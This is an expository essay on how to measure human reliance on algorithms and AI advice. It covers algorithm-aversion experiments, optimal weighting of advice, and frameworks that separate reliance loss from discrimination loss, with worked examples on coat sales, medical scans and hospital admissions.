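For example, suppose the inputs to the shop's algorithm are identical for two months. The manager forecast sales of 125 and 115 coats, and actual sales were 135 and 110. The squared errors add up to 125. Swapping the two forecasts would raise the total to 625, so the manager correctly gave the higher forecast to the month with higher sales. Someone guessing would get the order right half the time for one pair, but only once in 1,024 attempts for ten pairs in a row.

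Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and the researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. They compared the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for characteristics such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and heart failure.

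By ordinary measures, the doctors did no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the bad outcomes, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of those with bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors. A threshold of 7 raised accuracy to 79% but caught only 73% of the patients with bad outcomes, which few hospitals would accept.

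The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors knew something that was not included in the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. In the remaining pairs, a swap made no difference because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which can make bleeding much more dangerous but are not part of the score.

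The result shows that doctors' decisions contain information the score lacks, but not that doctors should override the score whenever they disagree with it. The 44 informative pairs are a small part of the sample, and the doctors' decisions also contained a lot of unnecessary caution. A test based on the score's nine inputs can't rule out that a better algorithm, with access to medication records, would make the doctors' contribution redundant. The test also needs plenty of data. With 100 pairs, 5 swaps would have made the decisions worse and 1 would have made them better, which is too few to rule out chance with much confidence.

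The researchers say the test also ignores the possibility that a decision changes the outcome, as when admitting a patient prevents a death. They add that it works badly when the algorithm has very many inputs, because close pairs are then hard to find; no two X-rays, for instance, are identical.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid the second problem by relaxing the requirement that cases be identical. They choose a class of algorithms, such as neural networks of a certain design, and sort the cases into groups within which no algorithm in that class can predict the outcome appreciably better than a constant prediction would. Cases in a group may look different to a person, but those algorithms can't use the differences. If an expert's predictions still go up and down with the outcomes inside a group, the expert is adding something, perhaps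 a fact missing from the data or a way of reading the data that the algorithms can't reproduce.

The method then fits a separate rule for each group that turns the expert's prediction into a final one. The rule gives the expert's predictions no weight if they are unrelated to the outcomes in that group. If they are related, Alur and colleagues prove that the rule has a lower mean squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, minus a small approximation error. Suppose that half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and that a doctor is right about 70% of those who have it and 70% of those who do not. The algorithms can do no better than give every patient a probability of 50%, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. The covariance is 0.10, so using the doctor's opinion lowers the error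 by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, to 0.21.

In an X-ray task of this kind, Alur and colleagues found that algorithms were at least as accurate as doctors overall. But doctors' judgement could improve the predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients before anyone knew the outcome. Human judgement also added substantial predictive value in cases where several algorithms agreed. A doctor may therefore have something to add even when algorithms agree, since algorithms trained on similar data can miss the same things.

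This gives an organisation a way to vary the weight on evidence instead of leaving each person to judge when a case is special. It needs a record of past cases with the algorithm's inputs, the expert's predictions and the outcomes, and it works only for kinds of exception that have come up often enough to be detected in that record. Meehl's broken leg might never have appeared in the sociologist's data. The reason to override the equation came from knowing how a broken leg affects a person's plans for the evening, and a judge facing a new kind of exception still has to rely on that sort of knowledge.

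## What are people compared with when they are called averse to algorithms?

Most studies of algorithm aversion compare people with a simpler standard than the optimal weight, which they do not calculate. The choice of standard largely determines whether people are judged averse. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions of algorithm aversion from 24 papers. None of the definitions refers to the optimal weight. Some apply the term only to people who turn down an algorithm that is recognisably better. Others apply it to a general distrust of algorithms, or to anyone who gives a computer's advice less weight than identical advice from a person.

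### The always-follow benchmark

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran the five experiments that made the term popular. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how successful real applicants had later become, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten, so nobody could average the two forecasts or switch between them.

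Before choosing, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and then saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The model forecast better than the participants in the paid round, missing by 22.1 percentiles on average against their 26.6, which made its forecasts worth $1.78 and theirs $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in the three other experiments that varied what people saw. In two of these, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Of everyone who saw both the model's and a human's results, 83% saw the model do better, yet the group as a whole was among the least likely to choose it. Even among those who saw the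 model do better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

These comparisons between groups show that watching a good algorithm make mistakes puts people off using it. That finding needs no standard of correct reliance, but the claim in the paper's subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms does. It assumes what we call the always-follow benchmark, under which anyone who does not adopt the answer of an algorithm that is better on average has made a mistake.

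How fair the benchmark is depends partly on what participants could know. Those who saw neither their own forecasting record nor the model's were told only that the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it using data from hundreds of students. Those who saw only the model's record knew the size of its errors but not of their own. Only the group that saw both records could compare them, and the records covered just 15 applicants. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people in that group did not see the model do better than they did. The financial advantage of using the model was also hard to notice. It averaged 40 cents over ten forecasts, with a standard deviation of $1.52, so many people would have earned at least as much from their own forecasts.

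The benchmark also ignores the possibility that the model's and the participants' errors would partly cancel out. The model's average error in the first experiment was 83% of the participants'. If neither was biased, giving the participant's forecast some weight would have reduced the squared error as long as the correlation between their errors was below roughly 0.83. In the airline task, the threshold was about 0.5. The correlation may well have been high, because both forecasters used the same facts and neither could foresee a student's luck after admission. But an experiment that makes people choose one forecast or the other can't show whether they would have combined the two sensibly.

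### The case for the benchmark

For a forced choice, though, the always-follow benchmark is right. If the only possible weights are 0 and 1, the two sources' errors can't offset each other, so the more accurate source gives the lower expected squared error however the errors are correlated. The participants who bet on themselves had larger errors and got none of the benefit of combining the two sources.

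Filiz and colleagues designed a version that also removes doubt about accuracy. Students played a businessperson who had to provide a service through either an algorithm or human experts. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, so the average payment was €4.80 with the algorithm and €4.40 with the experts. The students had no private information and no estimate of their own to contribute. Filiz and colleagues argue that aversion exists only when people clearly know that avoiding the algorithm lowers their expected utility. In this experiment, every student who chose the experts gave up 40 cents in expected payment.

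The numbers were the same in all six stories, but students chose the human experts more often when the story was more serious. The serious stories were about driving, medical scans and criminal files, and the others were about dating, recipes and weather forecasts. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people avoid the better option most often when the stakes are highest. But their standard counts only the student's own money. A student who thinks a person should assess a criminal file may have accepted a small loss on purpose.

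The benchmark becomes misleading when researchers apply it to settings where people can combine the two sources. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey show that people are much more willing to use a model's forecasts when they can change some of them. They asked 288 people to forecast 20 students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told participants that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, but not how accurate the participants' own forecasts would be. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule the model for half of the students, 73% did.

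A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing them. Very roughly, they moved 56% of the way to the model's forecasts. If such people had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and only their own, about two thirds would be counted as rejecting the model.

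### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice. They averaged earlier participants' guesses, so they could truthfully describe the result either as other people's estimate or as the output of an algorithm. In the body-weight task, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label. Logg and colleagues also tested two questions that were more subjective. When people predicted the chart positions of songs, the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm label and 0.21 for the human label. When they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Asked to predict the attraction result, 119 researchers expected participants to give the human label 0.14 more weight than the algorithm label.

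Because both groups received identical advice, differences in its accuracy can't explain the result. Logg and colleagues wanted this because they considered earlier comparisons hard to interpret. Nobody has a clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, they point out, so it is unclear what to conclude when people follow a doctor more or less often than an algorithm. Comparing labels avoids that problem but doesn't show whether either group gave the advice the right weight. The body-weight advice was an average of 415 guesses, and almost anyone should have given it far more than half the weight. By that standard, both groups relied on it too little, including the group that showed algorithm appreciation.

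Participants who receive identical advice can still have different information, because the label on the advice suggests how good it is likely to be. In a later experiment, participants gave a weight of 0.50 to advice labelled "an algorithm" and 0.35 to advice labelled "another participant". One student's guess is weak evidence, and an algorithm probably draws on more data. Someone who knows nothing else therefore has good reason to give the algorithm more weight, even if they don't like algorithms any better than people.

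Comparing responses to algorithmic and human advice also misses people who discount both. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people, so distrust of algorithms in particular does not explain why they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

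Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the advisor make mistakes, so these results are consistent with the 2015 experiments. They point out that people without that experience in the 2015 experiments also chose the model at least as readily as the human forecaster. They then reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those whose alternative was their own estimate. A study that offers people only their own judgment as the alternative therefore measures attachment to that judgment along with any distrust of algorithms.

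### Fixed weights of one half and one

Some researchers do specify a correct weight. In a further study with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described human advice as coming from one person picked at random from 314, and algorithmic advice as coming from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. They took the correct weights to be 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. If we compare only these two weights, participants showed appreciation for the algorithm. But their weights were too low by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person, so by the researchers' standard they underused the algorithm far more.

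Both fixed weights are sound for a typical participant in this study. Two equally accurate people deserve equal weight as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1. If the algorithm averages the 314 estimates and the participant guesses about as well as the others, all 315 guesses deserve the same weight, so the participant should get 1/315 and the algorithm 314/315, or 0.997. A bias that everyone shares does not change these weights, because it affects the participant's guess as much as the rest.

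But these assumptions can fail. An unusually skilled participant's own estimate deserves more weight than 1/315. Participants were also told only that the algorithm was based on other people's estimates, so they had to work out that it took an average. Someone who imagined a cruder calculation could reasonably give the algorithm's advice less weight.

Fixed weights do more harm when researchers apply them to a different pair of sources without showing that those sources' accuracies and error correlation justify them.

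### Preferences without performance data

Surveys often just ask people whether they would rather have a human or an algorithm decide. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. In their view, if the algorithm performs better, preferring the human appears to be a serious mistake, though there may be a good reason in a particular case. If nobody knows which is better, the preference may or may not be a mistake, and if people perform better, it does not seem to be one.

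A government agency or a company can use such answers to predict how much resistance to expect when it introduces an algorithm. The answers cannot show that anyone is using advice badly, because respondents receive no advice and make no estimates that could be checked for accuracy. People may also have sensible reasons that a general answer doesn't reveal. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but did worse than the best 10%. Someone who prefers a human judge could be right, provided they can tell which judges are that good.

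People's stated preferences may also differ from their behavior. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues in which people trusted algorithms for driving directions and weather forecasts, but strongly preferred human advice on romantic partners. Yet when Logg and colleagues had people predict romantic attraction, people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The tasks differed, since choosing a partner is more personal than guessing a stranger's taste. Still, anyone relying on a survey about romance would have expected the opposite result.

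### One participant judged by all the standards

We can compare the standards using the earlier example, in which the shop manager's typical error is 10 coats, the algorithm's is 6 and the error correlation is 0.3. Suppose the manager gives the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.6, and gives a weight of 0.45 to advice from a person with the same accuracy and error correlation as the algorithm.

| Standard | Weight for comparison | Verdict on the manager |
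|---|---|---|
| Always-follow benchmark, or a fixed weight of one | 1 | averse |
| Same advice from a person | 0.45 | appreciative |
| Fixed weight of one half | 0.5 | over-reliant |
| Stated preference | none | depends on what the manager answers |
| Optimal weight | 0.82 | slightly under-reliant |

The manager's expected squared error is 37.6, which is 15% above the lowest possible value of 32.8. Adopting the algorithm's forecast outright would lower the error to 36.0, so the always-follow benchmark is correct to favor more weight on the algorithm, but following it fully would remove only a third of the excess error. A manager who responded to being called "over-reliant" by moving to a weight of one half, the plain average, would raise the error to 43.0.

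Calling the manager "appreciative" is accurate, but it leaves out the manager's larger mistake, which is giving too little weight to the human advisor. The human's advice also deserves a weight of 0.82, but the manager gives it 0.45, which leaves a squared error of 46.4, or 42% above the minimum. The manager should give somewhat more weight to the algorithm and much more to the human.

This manager might not have counted as averse in the 2015 experiment. Someone who gives an algorithm more than half the weight presumably considers it the better forecaster and would choose it if they had to choose one. Under the hindsight benchmark, which depends on whether the advice turned out right, the verdict could change every month.

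### People with other aims

All these verdicts assume that the manager wants a small average error, and the optimal weight of 0.82 assumes squared error in particular. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, shows that the best prediction depends on the aim, using a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, mostly high ones. Predicting 3.2 gives the smallest squared error, 4 the smallest average miss, and 5 the best chance of being exactly right. Predicting 2.5 minimizes the worst possible miss, and only 0 is certain not to be too high.

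In 16 studies, Dietvorst found that people mostly try to be right and care less about how wrong they are when they miss. This extends *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020). Diminishing sensitivity means that an increase in error from 0 to 2 feels larger than one from 10 to 12. In that paper's nine studies, with 4,820 participants, people chose between forecasting methods by how likely each seemed to give a near-perfect answer. When all else was equal, they preferred the method whose performance varied more.

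*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes some of these experiments. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, the algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but the researchers made the outcomes less predictable for some participants. The harder the outcomes were to predict, the more often people chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

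This aim can reverse which forecast deserves more weight. Suppose the manager's forecast is exactly right in one month out of five. In the other months, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11.2 coats, so its mean squared error over all months is again 100. The algorithm's errors are independent of the manager's and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 coats.

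| Forecast | Mean squared error | Within one coat of actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 100 | 26% of months |
| Algorithm alone | 36 | 13% of months |
| Weight of 0.74 on the algorithm | 26.5 | 16% of months |

The algorithm deserves a weight of 0.74 if the aim is to minimize squared error, but almost none if the aim is only to be within one coat, because mixing in its forecasts spoils the manager's perfect ones. Under the always-follow benchmark, a manager with the second aim counts as averse to algorithms, even though giving the algorithm almost no weight is the right choice for that aim.

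Aiming for near-perfect forecasts excuses people for avoiding a model only if their own forecasts are more likely to be near perfect, which they were not in the 2015 experiments. The first experiment paid for near hits, and the model's forecasts still earned more. In the larger of the two airline experiments, the model ranked 12% of the states exactly right, while participants ranked 4% exactly right. Participants in that experiment also generally expected the model to have the better chance of a perfect answer, so a wish for perfection does not explain why they avoided it and would not have justified avoiding it.

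How researchers pay people can also affect the result. In the second of the 2015 experiments, some participants earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They chose the model less often than participants whose pay depended on their average error. The easier target had made them more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's.

People may also compare an algorithm with a target instead of with themselves. Chicago Booth reports another study in which participants believed that an algorithm would outperform them, but still chose human forecasts when they learned that it usually missed their performance goal. Dietvorst considers this unreasonable, because people should compare the algorithm with the alternative. That is right if a smaller miss is worth something. If only reaching the target counts, the better forecaster is the one that reaches it more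 often, which can be one that is less accurate on average but more variable.

The representative survey in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* found no sign of diminishing sensitivity, and no link between people's risk preferences and the number of algorithmic errors they would accept in three areas. But the survey looked at how many errors people tolerate, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied how people respond to the size of a forecast's error, so both findings can be true.

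Errors in one direction can also cost more than errors in the other. Say the manager forecasts sales of 100 coats and the algorithm forecasts 110. With a weight of 0.82 on the algorithm, the best forecast is 108.2, with a typical error of 5.7 coats. If a missed sale costs the shop three times as much as an unsold coat, and the errors are normally distributed, the manager should order enough to meet demand three times out of four, or about 112 coats. If an unsold coat costs three times as much as a missed sale, the manager should order about 104. A researcher who treats the order as a final forecast would calculate a weight of 1.2 in the first case and 0.43 in the second, even though the manager's belief about sales and trust in the algorithm are the same in both.

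Some people also value making the decision themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of a retiree who picks investments despite expecting a lower return than an automated adviser would earn. The retiree may enjoy the choice, want responsibility for it or hope to learn from it. Others find choosing stressful and may gladly leave it to an algorithm, even one that is no better than they are. If these people know what they are giving up, judging them by accuracy alone misdescribes them. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest telling people how much better the algorithm's results would be, which may make deciding for themselves less attractive. It would also help to show who still wants to decide after learning how much better the algorithm would do.

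The value of deciding for oneself can't explain everything in the 2015 experiments. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so neither option let them rely on their own. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

A person who prefers human advice may think that people are more accurate, or may dislike using algorithms whatever their accuracy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two in a model of someone who evaluates a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. The evaluator can see something of the work's quality but not all of it, and fills the gap with a belief about how able humans or algorithms usually are. Antoniou's measure of aversion is

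aversion = s × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here, s is the share of the evaluation that comes from prior belief. It is close to 1 when the quality of the work is hard to see and falls to 0 when the quality is obvious.

For example, an evaluator might believe that humans are 10 points better than algorithms in ability, and also have a 2-point dislike of algorithms relative to humans. When the work is as informative as the prior belief, s is one half and the total is 5 + 2 = 7. When the work is nine times as informative, s is one tenth and the total falls to 1 + 2 = 3. If the quality is completely clear, only the 2 points of dislike remain. So if aversion shrinks as quality becomes easier to see, it comes at least partly from beliefs, and if it stays the same, it comes from dislike. The two effects can also cancel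 out if someone thinks humans are more capable but prefers to deal with algorithms.

How to respond when people give algorithmic advice a low weight depends on the cause. A good track record can correct a mistaken belief about accuracy. Dislike makes people less accurate even when they have no facts wrong, and better data may not change it. A label comparison does not separate these causes, because a label can affect both what people expect and how they feel.

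In the 2015 experiments, seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, which explained part of their reluctance to choose it. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. That is compatible with dislike, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that their confidence question may not fully capture people's disdain for a model they have seen make mistakes.

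Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for every correct judgement. Some people got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that needed more judgement, where prior beliefs should matter more. The answers were the same for everyone, but some people learned that economists had written them, some learned that AI chatbots had, and some learned nothing about the source.

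People did not rate the economists' answers significantly better than the chatbots' on either kind of question, so the experiment found no aversion that could be traced to beliefs or dislike. A modest effect is still possible. Antoniou scored each person by the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. For the mathematical questions, a formal test ruled out differences of more than 1.5 points between the two sources. Changing one verdict moves the score by 2 points, so people could still have favoured the economists by up to three quarters of an answer out of five. For the questions that needed judgement, Antoniou reports only that the difference was not significant, and fewer than 70 people evaluated each source.

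## What counts as appropriate reliance?

In research on AI assistance, appropriate reliance most commonly means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Accepting incorrect advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. This is the hindsight benchmark, since nobody can apply it before knowing the right answer.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten compared people's final decisions with the advice and the truth. Another ten also used people's first answers, following a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues. They measured how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The last two assessed whether the AI's influence had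 helped or harmed the decision. All 22 therefore judged decisions by their outcomes.

### Good decisions that count as mistakes

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, and the algorithm is right about 80 of them. Nobody can tell which 80 from the patients, the algorithm's output or the doctor's confidence. The doctor should follow the algorithm every time, because for each patient it has an 80% chance of being right. That gives 80 right decisions, which is the most anyone could expect. Under the hindsight benchmark, however, the doctor has over-relied on the algorithm in the other 20 cases.

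The benchmark can also suggest the wrong remedy. A doctor who follows the algorithm for 90 of these patients, chosen at random, accepts 72 correct and 18 wrong answers and rejects 8 correct and 2 wrong ones, making 74 right decisions. Over-reliance accounts for 18 of the 26 mistakes, so it looks like the bigger problem, yet the doctor would do better by following the algorithm more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet most of their lost accuracy comes from accepting its wrong advice.

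Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, which is appropriate if the person follows whichever source is more likely to be right given what is known beforehand. This knowledge can include more than a track record. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones.

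A perfect score on the hindsight benchmark doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right and accept its answer then; otherwise they answer for themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both score perfectly on the benchmark, but Blake still gets nearly half the images wrong.

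### What the hindsight benchmark is good for

The benchmark does usefully measure how well people can tell good advice from bad. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, so accepting a bad path is a real mistake. In the experiments that Fok and Weld surveyed, explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone only when the explanations let people verify the answer, as in mazes and trivia questions.

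Comparing how often people accept correct advice with how often they accept wrong advice is informative even when they can't verify the advice. On yes-or-no questions, someone who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice will accept both equally often.

Researchers run into trouble when they treat the two rates as a single target. Schemmer and colleagues score people on how often they switch to correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, with 1 on both as the ideal. A doctor who always follows the algorithm scores 1 and 0, while one who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores 0.5 and 0.5, which is closer to the ideal on a graph of the two scores. But with the 100 patients above, the coin-tosser makes 50 right decisions and the doctor who always follows makes 80. The two scores don't include how often the advice is correct, which researchers need to know to decide how to trade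 one off against the other.

### Separating how often people rely from when they rely

Guo and colleagues replace the hindsight benchmark with what an ideal reasoner could expect to achieve. In their framework, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two. The reliance level is again the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, since nobody can say whose answer the person adopted when the two agree. The framework compares the person's actual score with three others:

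- The *rational baseline* is the expected score from using the same source every time, whichever of the two is better.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses accordingly.
- The *best result at a given reliance level* is what the same reasoner could expect if forced to adopt the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements. The reasoner would use it where the AI's advantage was greatest.

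The *reliance loss* comes from adopting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. It is the rational benchmark minus the best score possible when adopting the AI's answer as often as the person did. The *discrimination loss* comes from adopting the AI's answer in the wrong cases, and it is that best possible score minus the person's actual score.

For example, suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree about 100 scans. The algorithm is right about 45 of the 50 clear scans, 18 of the 30 blurred ones and 4 of the 20 that show an old implant. The doctor is right about the rest, but within each group the doctor cannot tell which scans the algorithm has misread. The table shows how many scans of each kind the doctor would leave to the algorithm, and how many diagnoses would then be right.

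| Rule | Clear | Blurred | Implant | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow (rational baseline) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 67 |
| Ideal reasoner (rational benchmark) | 50 | 30 | 0 | 79 |
| Best result at a reliance level of 85% | 50 | 30 | 5 | 76 |
| Actual doctor | 50 | 20 | 15 | 68 |

The doctor's reliance level of 85% is slightly above the best level of 80%, which causes a reliance loss of 3 diagnoses. The discrimination loss is 8, because the doctor overrules the algorithm on ten blurred scans, where it is usually right, and trusts it on most of the implant scans, where it is usually wrong. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that choosing well between the two sources could add. Here the gap is 12 diagnoses, of which the doctor has gained only 1, and the losses are 0.25 and 0.67.

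Telling this doctor to trust the algorithm less could easily backfire. If the doctor overrules it on five more implant scans, the number of correct diagnoses rises to 71, but if the five extra scans are clear ones, the number falls to 64. The doctor needs to know that the algorithm is less reliable on scans with implants.

Even the ideal reasoner in the table accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 correct ones, so the doctor could have avoided only 11 of their 32 mistakes with the information available. The hindsight benchmark counts all 32 against the doctor.

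The framework also deals with the earlier example, in which nothing distinguished the algorithm's 80 right answers from its 20 wrong ones. The baseline and the benchmark are then both 80. The doctor who follows the algorithm for 90 patients at random loses 6 right decisions, all of them to reliance loss. (These losses have to stay as counts, because the gap between baseline and benchmark is zero.)

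Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) object in *Under what influence* that this definition of appropriate reliance covers adopting the AI's answer when it is right but not rejecting it when it is wrong. The criticism is fair if we look only at the reliance level. A doctor who overruled the algorithm on 20 clear scans and followed it on the rest would have the right reliance level but get only 51 diagnoses correct. But the framework also captures this problem, as a discrimination loss of 28.

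Measuring losses in diagnoses, or in money if the experiment pays for accuracy, also separates serious errors from trivial ones. Overruling the algorithm loses 0.8 of a correct diagnosis on average when the scan is clear, but only 0.2 when it is blurred. If two sources are equally good in every case, any level of reliance gives the same score, so a person who is far from some "correct" level has lost nothing.

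Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework assumes the person chooses one of the two answers, so it doesn't suit quantities such as sales forecasts, where the best answer usually lies between the two. They also acknowledge that discrimination loss can arise because the person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or their own, and that these causes call for different remedies.

### Estimating the benchmark

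The baseline is easy to calculate from an experiment's data. Researchers count how often people were right before seeing the advice and how often the AI was right, and take the higher figure. The benchmark is harder because it requires the probability that each source is right in each kind of case. If there are only a few kinds, as with the scans, researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each source was right in each kind.

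Most experiments use reviews, exam questions or personal profiles, and no two of these are alike. If researchers treat each one as a separate kind of case, the ideal reasoner in effect knows the outcomes. In the example, the algorithm was either right or wrong about each scan, so a reasoner who treated every scan as unique would choose correctly all 100 times, and the estimated benchmark would be 100 instead of 79. This is overfitting, which means mistaking chance features of one set of data for patterns that would hold in new cases.

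Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. They calculate the upper bound without correcting for the overfitting. For the lower bound, they sort similar cases into groups and tell the reasoner only how often each source is right within a group. With a single group, the benchmark for the scans would fall to 67, the same as the baseline, and with the three natural groups it would be 79. To choose the number of groups, they form the groups on one part of the data and check the resulting score on another. If the score drops sharply on the new data, the groups are too small.

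An inflated benchmark makes people look worse than they are, and it can overstate both the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. If researchers treated every scan as unique, the best reliance level would seem to be 67%. The doctor's reliance loss would rise from 3 diagnoses to 18, and the discrimination loss from 8 to 14. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results, then repeated the analysis with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions.

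The estimate could also be too low because the ideal reasoner is given the person's first answer but not how sure the person was of it. A doctor may know that her answer was a guess, for example, but the benchmark leaves this out unless researchers record it.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with varying amounts of help from an AI. In all five conditions that showed the AI's prediction, people scored below the rational baseline. The baseline was also higher than the best score possible at their reliance levels, which means they followed the AI too rarely. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the AI was so much better at the task that people's own answers added almost nothing. Even an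 ideal reasoner would hardly have beaten the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

People did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words that influenced its prediction. The reliance loss was similar, but the discrimination loss was smaller when people saw the accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that seeing it helped people recognise when the AI was the better source. It's not obvious how, since the accuracy shown was the same for every review.

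Bansal and colleagues (2021) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. The reanalysis confirms that people relied on the AI too much, with or without explanations, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from adopting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. People also achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the better single source. A warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem, and would have helped only if people had applied it to the right questions.

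In Fogliato and colleagues' (2021) experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that predicting first lowered the reliance loss but slightly raised the discrimination loss, so the similar accuracy hid two opposite effects. People also predicted better with the AI's help than without it when they gave probabilities, but not when they answered yes or no.

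### Why following more advice can raise accuracy

An increase in accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at judging advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work this out for yes-or-no decisions. If people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, their expected accuracy is

share of advice followed × AI's accuracy + share rejected × (1 − AI's accuracy)

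If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows a random half of its advice will be right 50% of the time. Following 70% of the advice raises this to 58%, and following 90% raises it to 66%. Anything that makes people more compliant, such as a confident tone, will therefore improve their decisions as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

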